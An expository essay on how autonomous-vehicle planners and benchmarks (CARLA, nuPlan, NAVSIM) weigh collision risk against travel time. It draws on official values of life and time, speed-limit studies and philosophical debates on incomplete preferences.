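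Travel time affects the score through a penalty for driving more slowly than nearby traffic. The penalty applies after each quarter of the route, with a coefficient of up to 0.4 that depends on the difference in speed. A cautious car that incurred 0.3 in every quarter would total 1.2 and score 45.5, which is lower than the 50 given to a car that kept up with traffic and hit one pedestrian.

The current formula dates from March 2025. Under the earlier rules, every infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* set at 0.50 for a pedestrian and 0.60 for another vehicle. CARLA changed the formula because participants had discovered that they could score higher by ending the drive early than by trying to finish. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in every quarter of the route:

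| Share of route driven | Score with the old factor of 0.60 | Score with the current formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 13.0 | 26.3 |

The old formula gives this car its highest score if it stops halfway, while the current one always raises its score for continuing. That suits a competition whose organisers want to see complete routes, but it works by reducing the penalty for each additional collision. On a public road, a car that hit another vehicle every quarter of its route should stop.

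### Collisions and progress in nuPlan and NAVSIM

Two other widely used benchmarks, nuPlan and NAVSIM, treat a collision more severely. Motional's *nuplan-devkit* documents the scoring for nuPlan, which tests planners on situations from recorded human drives. A planner gets zero for a scenario if it causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, leaves the drivable area, or makes less than 20% of the progress that the human driver made. Hitting one traffic cone or similar object halves the score. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of four terms, each between 0 and 1:

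- progress compared with the human driver, with weight 5
- keeping at least 0.95 seconds from a projected collision, with weight 5
- keeping to the speed limit, with weight 4
- comfort, with weight 2

(Motional's table also prints a weight of 5 for driving in the right direction, but its scoring rules treat this as a multiplier.)

NAVSIM uses much shorter tests. The planner submits a four-second trajectory, and the simulator follows it while everyone else on the road repeats their recorded movements (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). The score measures progress against what a rule-based planner could safely achieve (*MORE*, 2026). In both versions of NAVSIM, an at-fault collision with another road user sets the score to zero. In the first version, the averaged terms are progress and time to collision, with weight 5 each, and comfort, with weight 2 (*Driving on Registers*, 2026). The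 second version adds traffic lights and driving direction to the terms that multiply the score. Its averaged terms are progress and time to collision, with official weights of 5 each, and lane keeping and two measures of comfort, with 2 each (*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

*Driving on Registers* points out that the averaged terms "allow compromise" while a zero in a multiplied term makes the whole score zero. Within one scenario, no amount of progress can make up for hitting someone. But the benchmarks also average over scenarios, so progress in some can make up for a crash in another. In nuPlan, progress counts for 5/16 of the score, so gaining 10 percentage points of progress adds about 0.031. Doing this in 32 scenarios adds exactly 1 point in total, which is what a planner loses by causing a crash in one scenario that would otherwise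 have been perfect.

One collision can therefore be expressed in seconds. In nuPlan, a crash lowers the score by as much as losing all progress in 16/5, or 3.2, scenes. The times in the table are based on assumed lengths of 20 seconds per nuPlan scenario, the maximum length of a scene in the dataset, and 4 seconds for NAVSIM.

| Benchmark | Share of score for progress | Scenes of progress per collision | Seconds of progress per collision |
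|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 5/16 | 3.2 | 64 |
| NAVSIM, first version | 5/12 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| NAVSIM, second version (single stage) | 5/16 | 3.2 | 12.8 |

A near miss that fails the time-to-collision test lowers the score as much as making no progress in a scene, because the two terms have the same weight.

Staying parked also scores very differently in the two benchmarks. In nuPlan it scores zero wherever the human driver made real progress, the same as causing a crash, so a planner that usually crashes still outscores one that never moves. In NAVSIM, a stationary car that fails only on progress scores 7/12 in the first version and 11/16 in the second. Assuming all its other drives are perfect, a moving car scores higher only if it crashes in fewer than 5 of 12 scenes in the first version, or 5 of 16 in the second. At 36 km/h, the indifference points would be about 0.08 and 0.11 km per collision,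 close to that of the intersection reward in the audit.

These benchmarks are designed to compare planners, not to decide whether a car should be on the road. NAVSIM also filters its scenes, so a collision every tenth of a kilometre there does not imply the same frequency in ordinary traffic. The rates matter if a developer uses the scores to choose between a faster planner and a safer one.

Such a developer would also have to check which version of a score a paper reports. *WAM Flow* (2026) gives a formula for the second version of NAVSIM with weights that add up to 22 instead of 16, which would raise the penalty for a collision from 12.8 to 17.6 seconds of progress. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates results obtained before and after a correction to the official software. In the two-stage form of the test, the score for the original scene is multiplied by a weighted average of the scores for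 follow-up scenes, so a crash in the original scene reduces the total score to zero, while a crash in one follow-up scene removes only that scene's share.

Some researchers now use these scores to train driving models as well as test them, so the benchmark's weights can influence how the car drives. *Driving on Registers* includes a term based on the score in its training. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) trains a model on both human demonstrations and rule-based experts, adds measures for traffic lights, lane keeping and comfort, and reports a NAVSIM score of 91.0%. Outside research papers, Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* adapts the second NAVSIM score to evaluate trajectories from Autoware, an open-source driving system, and combines the terms for a single trajectory in the same way.

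### Rates learned from human drivers

Imitation learning trains software to reproduce what human drivers did, so nobody has to choose a weight for collisions or time. If the recorded drivers wait for 8-second gaps before turning left, the software learns to do the same. It thereby adopts whatever balance of risk and delay led them to wait that long, along with any habits a regulator would object to. If some drivers take 6-second gaps and others wait for 10, software that averages them may settle on 8, which matches neither group.

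The usual training method also introduces its own rate. It penalises the distance between the software's trajectory and the human's, and a simple measure of distance is the same in every direction, so passing a cyclist half a metre closer than the human did counts the same as passing half a metre further away. One of nuPlan's three challenges scores planners in a similar way. It checks whether the planned positions and headings stay close enough to the human's, with an average error of up to 8 metres allowed. It has no collision term, so a plan that hits a pedestrian could still get full marks.

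Human driving affects the second NAVSIM score too. If the recorded driver violated one of the criteria in a scene, the planner gets full marks on that criterion whatever it does. This filter is reasonable if the driver left the lane to get around a parked van, since a planner should be free to do the same. But it does not compare how dangerous the driver's and the planner's violations were, so a planner that swerves out in front of a lorry gets the same exemption for leaving its lane.

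Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour is the best choice, or close to it. The recordings contain so few crashes that the reward has to be inferred from choices such as which gap to take.

Take the left turn with ten oncoming cars a minute again. Suppose a driver consistently holds out for an 8-second gap but not for a 10-second one, and that these invented figures describe the risk:

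- Taking the 6-second gap adds 1 in a million to the collision probability, compared with the 8-second gap. The driver waits an extra 4.5 seconds on average to avoid this, so the trade-off rate is at least 4.5 million seconds per collision, or 52 days.
- Taking the 8-second gap adds 1 in 10 million, compared with the 10-second gap. The driver won't wait another 7 seconds to avoid this, so the rate is at most 70 million seconds per collision, or about 2.2 years.

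Every rate between 52 days and 2.2 years fits what the driver did. Watching the same driver in heavier and lighter traffic would narrow the range, because the extra time spent waiting for a longer gap changes with traffic. These observations would not correct an error in the risk figures. If the true differences in risk were ten times as large, both limits would be a tenth of their current values.

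Drivers' beliefs about risk matter as well. Someone who thinks the 6-second gap is dangerous and cares moderately about collisions may behave exactly like someone who thinks it is fairly safe and cares a great deal about them. The recordings show only the combined effect of belief and weight. An algorithm that assumes drivers know the true risk will infer the wrong weight for both, and using the resulting rate would treat their mistakes about the road as preferences.

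A driver may also wait for reasons that the algorithm doesn't account for. Knox and colleagues note that most of these methods learn only the weights, after a designer has chosen what the reward should measure. If a driver waits for the longer gap because hard acceleration upsets a passenger, and the designer left out comfort, the algorithm may fit the wait by raising the collision weight. A neural network can also learn what to measure, but then there may be no collision weight for an engineer to read.

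Learned rewards are also hard to check. Knox and colleagues point out that checking one properly would require already knowing the correct utility, and that blind trust is unacceptable when a mistake can kill someone. They suggest applying their own tests to learned rewards. An engineer could calculate a learned reward's indifference point to find out whether it is as lenient as the nine in the audit, even without knowing which rate the human drivers used.

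## Pricing lives and minutes in money: the case and the objections

With time valued at $20 an hour, the intersection reward in the audit by Knox and colleagues priced a collision at $1.11, the value of 200 seconds of delay. The crowd reward priced one at about $13 at the software's average speed, and a crash in a nuPlan scenario costs a planner as much as 36 cents' worth of progress. Designers probably wouldn't choose those prices on purpose. One good reason to express the whole utility in money, as Knox and colleagues propose, is that it makes mistakes of this size obvious. A regulator can argue that the figure per death should be $40 million instead of $14 million, but would find it much harder to dispute a collision weight of 6 on a scale from 1 to 10.

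There is also a case for using the same rate everywhere, whatever the rate is. Suppose a fleet's software gives up 20 years of travel time per death prevented when it slows beside parked cars, but 400 years per death prevented when it waits at left turns. Slowing slightly more beside parked cars would cost 20 years and prevent one death. Taking slightly shorter gaps at left turns would save 200 years and cause half an expected death. Together, the two changes save 180 years and half a life. While the rates differ, a developer can usually find a pair of changes that reduces both deaths and delay, but only by working out the rates first. (The argument treats a death beside the parked cars and a death at the junction as interchangeable, which some of the objections below dispute.)

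### How governments price a life and an hour

Governments already combine deaths and delays in one sum when they decide which roads to build. This requires a price for each, which economists estimate from people's choices.

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money that official appraisals assign to preventing one expected death. It describes what people pay to avoid small risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $140 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14 million to prevent one expected death. Economists often estimate the value from wages instead. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death pays $1,400 a year more than a similar safe job, the implied value is also $14 million. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation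 of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million in 2025 terms, up from $9.1 million in 2012 because prices and real incomes have risen.

Researchers estimate the value of travel time from people's choices, such as between a toll road and a slower free one, or by asking them to choose between hypothetical trips. A driver who pays $3 to save nine minutes values an hour at $20 or more. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) values an hour of local personal travel at 50% of hourly household income, and gives a range of 35% to 60% for testing results. In 2015, the median household income of $56,516, divided by 2,080 working hours, was $27.20 an hour, so an hour of this travel was valued at $13.60. The guidance values business travel at the full cost of employing the traveller.

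A worked example in the US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) prices both time and deaths, in 2024 dollars. Trains at a level crossing delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, with an average of 1.52 people per car. At $21.80 an hour, the lost time is worth $403,155 a year. Seven people have died at the crossing in ten years, which at $13.7 million each comes to $9.59 million a year. Separating the road from the railway costs $50 million. With future sums discounted at 7% a year, that cost comes to $41 million and ten years of benefits to about $57 million, so the project is worth building. An appraiser who left out the deaths because they refused to price them would have rejected it, since the time savings alone are worth only about $2.3 million.

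Dividing $13.7 million by $21.80 gives the trade-off rate behind this sum, about 628,000 hours or 72 years per expected death.

Other countries price time differently. The US Department of Transportation converted several European values of commuting drivers' time to 2008 dollars, and got $6.77 an hour for Sweden, $9.15 for the UK and $18.52 for Spain. If Sweden and Spain put the same value on a life, a death would equal 2.7 times as many hours in Sweden as in Spain. Part of this gap may come from the age of the estimates, which date from 1994 for Sweden and 2005 for Spain.

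### The running example in cents

With round figures of $14 million per expected death and $20 per hour of travel time, one expected death equals 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. The fast trip in the running example saves 190 years per extra expected death, so it is the better choice at these values. On a single trip, the minute saved is worth 33 cents and the extra 1-in-100-million chance of a death costs 14 cents.

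The choice changes with the inputs:

| Change to the inputs | Value of time saved | Cost of added risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 cents | 14 cents | fast |
| Two passengers | 67 cents | 14 cents | fast |
| Time worth $14 an hour (35% of income) | 23 cents | 14 cents | fast |
| Time worth $8 an hour | 13 cents | 14 cents | slow |
| Added risk of 3 in 100 million | 33 cents | 42 cents | slow |
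| Time worth $14 an hour, added risk of 2 in 100 million | 23 cents | 28 cents | slow |
| No passengers | 0 cents | 14 cents | slow |

If only one input changes, the slow trip becomes the better choice once the value of a life rises above $33 million, the value of an hour falls below $8.40 or the added risk exceeds 2.4 in 100 million. An error in the risk estimate is much more plausible than a value of life of $33 million, which would be more than twice the official figure. A developer would need hundreds of millions of trips to tell an added risk of 1 in 100 million from one of 3 in 100 million by counting deaths, and until then would have to rely on a model. Stating the price openly doesn't make the risk estimate more accurate. Counting nonfatal injuries would further raise the cost of the fast trip.

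A low value of time is plausible in an automated car too. The US Department of Transportation notes that faster travel may add little to the productivity of passengers who can work on the way, which implies that the time saved is worth less. Most of the evidence on car travel comes from drivers, and someone who can read or sleep in a robotaxi may not pay $20 to shorten the trip by an hour. When the car is empty, as the robotaxi in Santa Monica was, a faster trip saves no passenger time, although it lets the operator pick up the next customer sooner.

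### What speed limits reveal

Societies also trade lives for time without publishing a rate, and economists have tried to infer the rate from what societies do. In 1974 a US law capped speed limits at 55 mph nationwide. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstate highways, and 40 states immediately did. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) used this change as an experiment in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*. In the 21 states with complete data, the new limit raised speeds by about 2 mph, or 3.5%, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death, worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars at the average hourly wage.

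*Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, a companion paper by Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), makes the calculation easier to follow. Before the speed limit rose, people spent about 1.18 million hours on these roads for every death. After it rose, each 10% increase in deaths came with a fall of 1% to 1.1% in travel time, so each additional death corresponded to about 118,000 to 130,000 hours saved. A simple comparison of speeds and deaths shows almost no relationship, because drivers slow down when a road is dangerous, for example in bad weather. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore used only the differences in speed that came from the new limit, comparing the affected roads with similar roads that kept the old limit and with roads in seven states that didn't raise it.

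A state that raised its speed limit presumably thought the hours saved were worth more than the lives lost. If so, these states would have given up at most 125,000 hours, or 14 years, to prevent a death, and perhaps fewer. That maximum is a fifth of the rate in the federal guidance. A planner that used it would accept up to 13 times the added risk in the running example to save the same minute.

The estimate is imprecise, however. Results for single states range from minus $1.12 million per death in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. Chance alone could explain this spread. Only three of the 21 state results are statistically significant, and those three average $2.31 million, twice the average for all 21. If journals published only significant results, readers would see the higher figure. Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect that the same bias affects estimates of the value of a statistical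 life in other settings. They also criticise the wage studies, because workers do not end up in dangerous jobs at random.

Treating the states' choice as a considered price also assumes that legislators understood the danger and voted as a typical driver would have wanted. In support, Ashenfelter and Greenstone cite a widely circulated 1984 report on speed and road deaths and note that none of the states later reversed its decision. But a state may keep a bad policy for years, and van Benthem (2015) concluded in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* that this one was bad. He studied limit increases in the western United States and counted fuel, air pollution and all accidents, not only fatal ones. Raising the limit by 10 mph led to 34–60% more fatal accidents and a 9% higher rate of fetal deaths near the affected freeways. The total costs were two to seven times the benefits. In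 an earlier draft, *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways?*, van Benthem (2011) also pointed out that the seven states that kept the old limit were all in the Northeast, so a bad winter in the Midwest could distort a comparison between states.

Individual drivers may misjudge the trade-off as well. Redelmeier and Bayoumi (2010), in *Time Lost by Driving Fast in the United States*, compared risk with delay in hours rather than money. They modelled the time Americans lose to travel and the life expectancy they lose to crashes, and looked for the speed that minimised the total. Each hour of driving shortened life expectancy by about 20 minutes. The best average speed was 3.0 km/h slower than the actual one (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 4.1). Slowing down by that much would prevent about 11,000 crashes a day and save the average driver 3.6 hours a year, after allowing for longer journeys. If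 this is right, planners that learn from human drivers are learning from people who drive too fast even for someone who cares only about time.

The same method favours the fast trip in the running example. If each victim loses 40 years of life, the fast trip saves 190 years of travel time for every 40 years of life lost. The results differ because the example assumes much safer driving than Redelmeier and Bayoumi found. Its slow trip reduces life expectancy by about 2.5 minutes per hour on the road, compared with their 20. Their method also has a built-in exchange rate, since it treats an hour in a car as equal to an hour of lost life. The federal rate of 72 years of travel time per death is stricter, because few people who die on the roads had 72 years left to live.

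### Does everyone already trade lives for convenience?

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that anyone who accepts ordinary speed limits already trades lives for convenience. Lowering the limits would prevent some deaths, and the main drawback would be longer trips for drivers. Most people know this and don't think it wrong to leave the limits where they are, so they can't consistently believe that no amount of convenience could outweigh a death.

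Supporters of Vision Zero, a policy that aims to eliminate road deaths, often accept this reasoning and conclude that speed limits are too high. But if no convenience outweighs a death, a somewhat lower limit is also too high, because cars still kill people at 20 mph and lowering the limit to 15 would again only lengthen trips. Anyone who holds this principle has to keep lowering the limit until driving is hardly worth the trouble.

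Another response is to distinguish between causing deaths and allowing them. A government that sets a limit of 65 mph lets drivers go that fast but doesn't make them. This distinction is less help to a company that writes a planner, because its software picks the speed. The company might answer that passengers agree to the risk when they get in, but pedestrians and people in other cars haven't agreed to it.

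The argument, if it works, rules out an infinite trade-off rate but doesn't favour any particular finite one. A person can accept it and still think that 14 years per death is far too low, or that 400 years is about right.

### Passengers save the time and pedestrians take the risk

A worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job takes on the risk personally, but when a planner speeds up beside parked cars, the passenger saves time while a child on the pavement bears much of the risk. Transportation for America (2022), a campaign group, makes a similar complaint about slip lanes, which let cars turn at a junction without stopping and often cut through a marked pedestrian crossing. Drivers save time, while people on foot, who are more likely to be poor, face longer and more dangerous crossings.

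The obvious reply is that a proper utility counts everyone, and leaving people out does change the result. Suppose passengers bear 30% of the added risk in the running example. A planner that counted only their risk would save the minute at an added risk of up to 7.9 in 100 million, while one that counted everyone's would stop at 2.4 in 100 million. Van Benthem's study of western speed limits found a similar gap. For a driver weighing only private costs and benefits, going faster was worthwhile at any value of life up to $6.0 million. For society as a whole, higher limits were justified only if a life was worth less than about $0.9–2.0 million. Elvik (2018) shows with numerical examples that the best speed limit also tends to be lower when the calculation includes motor traffic's effects on walking and cycling.

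The sum should also include pedestrians' time. The US Department of Transportation values time spent walking, or waiting outside a vehicle, at 100% of hourly income, twice the rate for sitting in a car on a local trip. By that measure, a robotaxi does more harm than good if it saves its one passenger ten seconds by making one pedestrian wait ten seconds at a crossing.

Counting the risk to pedestrians doesn't compensate them for it. In the example, the passenger gains 33 cents and everyone together bears a risk worth 14 cents, so the passenger could pay for all of the risk and still come out ahead, but normally passengers don't pay. An operator could add a few cents to each fare and spend the money on safer crossings, which would resemble the tax on speed that van Benthem calls ideal in his draft. This would address much of the complaint about who gains, but not the objection that pedestrians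 never agreed to accept risk in exchange for money.

### A price for chosen risks and a price for imposed ones

The $14 million figure comes largely from risks that people take on themselves, and the same price may not apply to risks that they impose on others. The legal scholar Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits. He bases this on autonomy rather than welfare. A serious injury interferes with almost anything a person might want to do with their life, and few benefits expand a person's options as much as such an injury restricts them. American safety regulations often require more precaution than a cost-benefit analysis would, and Keating thinks there is good reason for this, though many economists call it irrational.

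A rule can require more precaution than the sum justifies and still allow some trades. Keating's (2005) *Pricelessness and Life*, an essay on fellow legal scholar Guido Calabresi, describes accident law as committed both to the ideal that life is beyond price and to the practice of pricing it, with lives traded even for "mere convenience".

A weighted sum can allow for extra precaution by putting a higher price on risk imposed on people outside the car. Suppose again that passengers bear 30% of the added risk in the example, and that the planner values a death outside the car at $42 million, three times the usual amount. The added risk then costs 33.6 cents and the minute saved is worth 33.3 cents, so the planner chooses the slow trip by a fraction of a cent. If it only doubled the usual amount, it would still choose the fast trip.

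Using the multiplier keeps the single utility but gives up much of what made the official price attractive. Economists can defend $14 million by pointing to what people pay to reduce risk and what they accept to bear it. They can't defend the multiplier that way, because pedestrians aren't asked to agree on a price for the risk that passing cars impose on them. Someone has to choose the multiplier on moral grounds and argue for it in public.

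Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so over a lifetime each might gain about as much from shorter trips as they lose from the added risk. Where that holds, a single price for risk to passengers and risk to pedestrians is easier to defend. It doesn't hold for people who never ride in these cars, or for children who play on streets that robotaxis use as a shortcut.

### Whose income sets the price

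Richer people pay more to avoid risk and to save time, so prices taken from behaviour depend on income. If a planner used each passenger's own value of time, it would choose the faster trip for someone who valued an hour at $60 as long as the added risk was no more than 7.1 in 100 million. For someone who valued an hour at $10, the limit would be 1.2 in 100 million. Pedestrians would therefore face more danger from cars carrying richer passengers.

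The US Department of Transportation bases its values of travel time on the median household and advises against separate values for richer and poorer travellers who use similar kinds of transport. It also uses a single value of a statistical life for the whole country. But for personal trips by air and high-speed rail, the department multiplies the value of time by 1.9 because air travellers have higher incomes. A robotaxi company could cite that precedent to justify a faster setting for premium customers, and a regulator who wanted to prevent this would have to forbid it explicitly.

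A planner that uses national average prices for life and time depends only on their ratio, which changes less with income than either price does. Between 2015 and 2024, the US values of a life and of an hour both rose by roughly half, but the number of hours equal in value to one death fell only from about 700,000 to about 630,000. The serious problems arise when a planner combines one person's price for time with another person's price for risk.

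### Can minutes add up to a life?

The fast trip saves 100 million people a minute each and kills one more person. Many people think this is a bad trade no matter how many minutes are saved in total, because no single passenger gains anything that matters.

One version of this objection is that people get no benefit from very small time savings, as some research suggests. The US Department of Transportation still counts every minute in full, reasoning that nobody has found a convincing threshold and that large savings consist of many small ones. The second reason is even stronger for a planner, because each of its choices saves only a fraction of a second. If it ignored every saving of less than a second, it could lengthen a trip through many small delays without counting any of them.

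Small savings also add up within one life. A passenger who takes two such trips a day for 50 years saves 25 days in total. If the passenger bore all the added risk, it would amount to about a 1-in-2,700 chance of death, or roughly five days of lost life expectancy if a death takes away 40 years of life. Most people would notice a gain of 25 days, so the choice is no longer between a life and trivial benefits, although this reasoning again applies only to people who both gain the time and bear the risk.

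The moral version holds that small benefits to different people never outweigh a death, even if every one of them is real. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most people are committed to denying this. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since those risks would lead to five expected deaths. It is also better for five million people each to run that risk than for all of them to have a day-long headache, and people make this sort of choice when they drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller. One death is therefore better than five million such headaches.

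The first comparison is easier to reject than it looks, because someone may think it unfair to put the whole burden on one person and prefer to spread the risk, even if that means four more expected deaths. But that view gives little reason to choose the slow trip, since routine driving already spreads its risks over many people whom a developer could not identify beforehand. The concern about fairness matters more once a child has stepped into the road and one person faces most of the danger.

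Anyone who would cross town for aspirin will find it hard to reject the second comparison. People who accept both comparisons but still believe that a death is worse than any number of headaches prefer the death to the risks, the risks to the headaches, and the headaches to the death. These preferences are circular, so we can't represent them by assigning one number to each option.

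## Preferences that no single number can represent

Some people who object to combining safety and travel time think that certain trips can't be ranked against each other. Others can rank every pair of trips but always put safety first. Both views rule out a single utility, for different reasons. Most people who object don't have circular preferences like the ones at the end of Norcross's argument.

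### The conditions for a utility

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility can represent. They considered preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Every car trip is a gamble in this sense, because it carries some chance of a crash. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the four conditions of their theorem:

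- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however unfair the coin.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

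If someone's preferences meet all four conditions, and only then, we can give each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average.

The exchange rate between collision risk and travel time comes from the preferences, so the conditions don't need a common unit. A trip might end in safe arrival after 540 seconds, safe arrival after 600 seconds, or a fatal collision. By continuity, there is some probability q of the collision at which a person is indifferent between a certain 600-second trip and a gamble that otherwise gets them there in 540. If each second of travel lowers utility by 1, a fatal collision must lower it by about 60/q. When q is 1 in 100 million, that is 6 billion seconds, or 190 years, and the two trips in the running example tie at this rate.

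Someone who denies completeness can say that no exact q exists, because over a range of probabilities neither option is better, nor are they equally good. Someone who gives safety strict priority denies continuity and says that every q above zero is too high.

### The small-improvement argument

Completeness has had critics from the start. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) recounts that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" that completeness was a suitable idealisation. In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote that completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people ought to choose.

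The best-known argument against completeness is the small-improvement argument, which the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang developed. Suppose a passenger knows all the figures in the running example, thinks them over and finds neither trip better. The passenger then hears of a slightly faster version of the fast trip, which takes 539 seconds at the same risk. It is clearly better than the original fast trip, but the passenger still doesn't find it better than the slow one. If the original two trips had been equally good, any improvement to one of them would have made it the better trip. So they were not equally good, and since neither was better, completeness fails.

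The argument holds even when the improvement is noticeable. A 530-second trip would save 222 years per expected death instead of 190, and a passenger who couldn't decide at 190 might well still be undecided at 222.

A defender of completeness can reply that the passenger has an exact rate but doesn't know it. Similarly, someone who guesses that two people are about the same height won't change their mind when one of them puts on thicker socks, even though the heights can be compared exactly. This is somewhat plausible, because nobody has a feel for a probability of 1 in 100 million. But a person who is unsure about a height can measure it, whereas the passenger already has all the figures, and it is hard to say what further fact would settle whether the right rate is 190 years or 191. Forcing the passenger to choose wouldn't settle it either, because people who have to choose will pick something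 even if they have no preference.

### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about how the two trips are related. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz holds that such options are incomparable (he calls them "incommensurable"), so it is false that either trip is better. On this view, a passenger who has weighed everything may take either trip.

Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that such options are comparable. A 540-second trip with a 1-in-1,000 chance of death is plainly worse than the slow trip, so the two are comparable. Suppose that chance then falls in tiny steps to 3 in 100 million. Chang thinks that such a small change in one respect can't make two comparable options incomparable, so the final fast trip must still be comparable with the slow one. Since neither is better and they aren't equally good, they must stand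 in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

Arguments with many tiny steps often go wrong, however. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but taking enough of them does. John Broome's *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) argues that "better than" is vague, as "heap" is. On this view, the fast trip is definitely better if it saves enough time and definitely worse if it saves very little. In between, it is neither true nor false that the fast trip is better.

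Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. Suppose the trips are incomparable over a range of rates with vague edges. At one edge, it is false that the slow trip is better, but neither true nor false that the fast trip is. There is then a stronger case for calling the fast trip better. Broome's principle is that the option with the stronger case is better, so the fast trip is better, which contradicts the assumption that this was vague. A range of incomparability would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe. Other philosophers have rejected the principle, and the argument fails without it.

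For a developer, these views differ mainly in what it means to pick a rate from the undecided range. On Broome's view, the developer makes a vague standard precise, much as a law does when it sets the age of adulthood at 18. On Raz's view, the developer picks one of several permissible rates. Chang holds that a person can commit to one of two options on a par and so create a reason for choosing it. A company that decides to be known for cautious driving might be doing this.

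### Using a range of rates

A set of utilities, rather than a single one, can represent incomplete preferences. An option is at least as good as another only if every utility in the set ranks it at least as high. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) likens this to a unanimous vote by several decision makers, each with complete preferences. In driving, the decision makers could be real people. Knox and colleagues say a utility should reflect the interests of passengers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians and local residents, among others, and they expect the weight on each group's interests to vary by vehicle and region.

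Suppose that every rate from 50 to 300 years per death is admissible. An added risk of 1 in 100 million is then worth between 16 and 95 seconds. The fast trip in the running example saves 60 seconds, so it wins at rates below 190 years and loses at rates above. The range gives no verdict on it, though it does on some other trips with the same added risk:

| Time saved | Better trip at 50 years per death | Better trip at 300 years per death | Verdict |
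|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | slow | slow | slow |
| 60 seconds | fast | slow | none |
| 61 seconds | fast | slow | none |
| 100 seconds | fast | fast | fast |

The second and third rows reproduce the small-improvement argument, since saving one more second still doesn't determine which trip is better. Checking the two ends of the range is enough, because the difference in score between two trips changes steadily with the rate.

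McCarthy and colleagues show that a set of utilities can represent incomplete preferences only if the preferences satisfy independence and a form of continuity. These two conditions are always enough if the options can differ in only countably many independent ways, but not otherwise. (Countably many things can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends.) A planner that distinguishes a finite number of outcomes meets this restriction.

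With more than two options, a developer must also decide what it means for one to lose at every rate. In the earlier cyclist example, waiting, overtaking slowly and overtaking at once had (risk, delay) scores of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). Suppose the rate, which is the risk weight divided by the delay weight, can be anything from 1/2 to 2. As before, the slow overtake is never the best option. But neither alternative beats it at every rate, because it beats waiting at 1/2 and beats overtaking at once at 2. A planner will therefore drop the slow overtake if it discards every option that is never best, but keep it if it discards only options that a single rival beats at every rate.

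Either way, the planner may still have several options left and has to choose one. Suppose the developer programs it to choose the safer of two trips whenever the range doesn't determine which is better. It will then choose the faster trip only if that saves more than 300 years per expected death, exactly as it would with a single rate of 300 years. Similarly, defaulting to the faster trip is equivalent to using a single rate of 50 years.

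### Can incomplete preferences lead to a sure loss?

One objection to incomplete preferences is that someone who has them can take a series of permissible steps and end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose a developer uses the range from 50 to 300 years, and the fleet starts with the slow setting. An engineer proposes an update to the fast setting. The trade falls within the range, so the developer may accept it. A second update then brings the risk back down to 2 in 100 million but lengthens trips to 605 seconds. It adds 65 seconds to the fast setting's trip time to remove a risk of 1 in 100 million, or 206 years per death prevented. That is also within the range, so the developer may accept it too. The fleet now has its original level of risk and trips that are five seconds longer, which is worse than the original setting at every rate.

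A developer with a single rate could not accept both updates, because the first makes sense only at a rate of 190 years or less and the second only at 206 years or more.

Similar losses could occur within a single drive because the planner replans constantly. A car might start a left turn and then stop halfway, blocking the oncoming lane, because the range permits each choice.

Defenders of incomplete preferences point out that the range permits these steps but doesn't require them. A person can decline the second update, but software needs a rule that makes it decline. One such rule is to compare whole sequences of choices in advance and reject any sequence that is worse than another at every rate. This works when the later options are foreseeable, which they often aren't in traffic. Another rule is to refuse any option that is worse, at every rate, than one turned down earlier. A developer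 who had given up the 600-second setting would then refuse the 605-second one. But under this rule, two cars facing identical options might choose differently because they had rejected different options earlier.

Neither rule prevents losses from separate choices unless it is applied to them together. Say a planner accepts an added risk of 1 in 100 million beside some parked cars to save 20 seconds, then refuses the same added risk at a left turn, where it would save 90 seconds. These trades save 63 and 285 years per expected death, so the range doesn't determine whether to accept either one. But if the planner had refused the first trade and accepted the second, the total risk would have been the same and the passenger would have arrived 70 seconds sooner.

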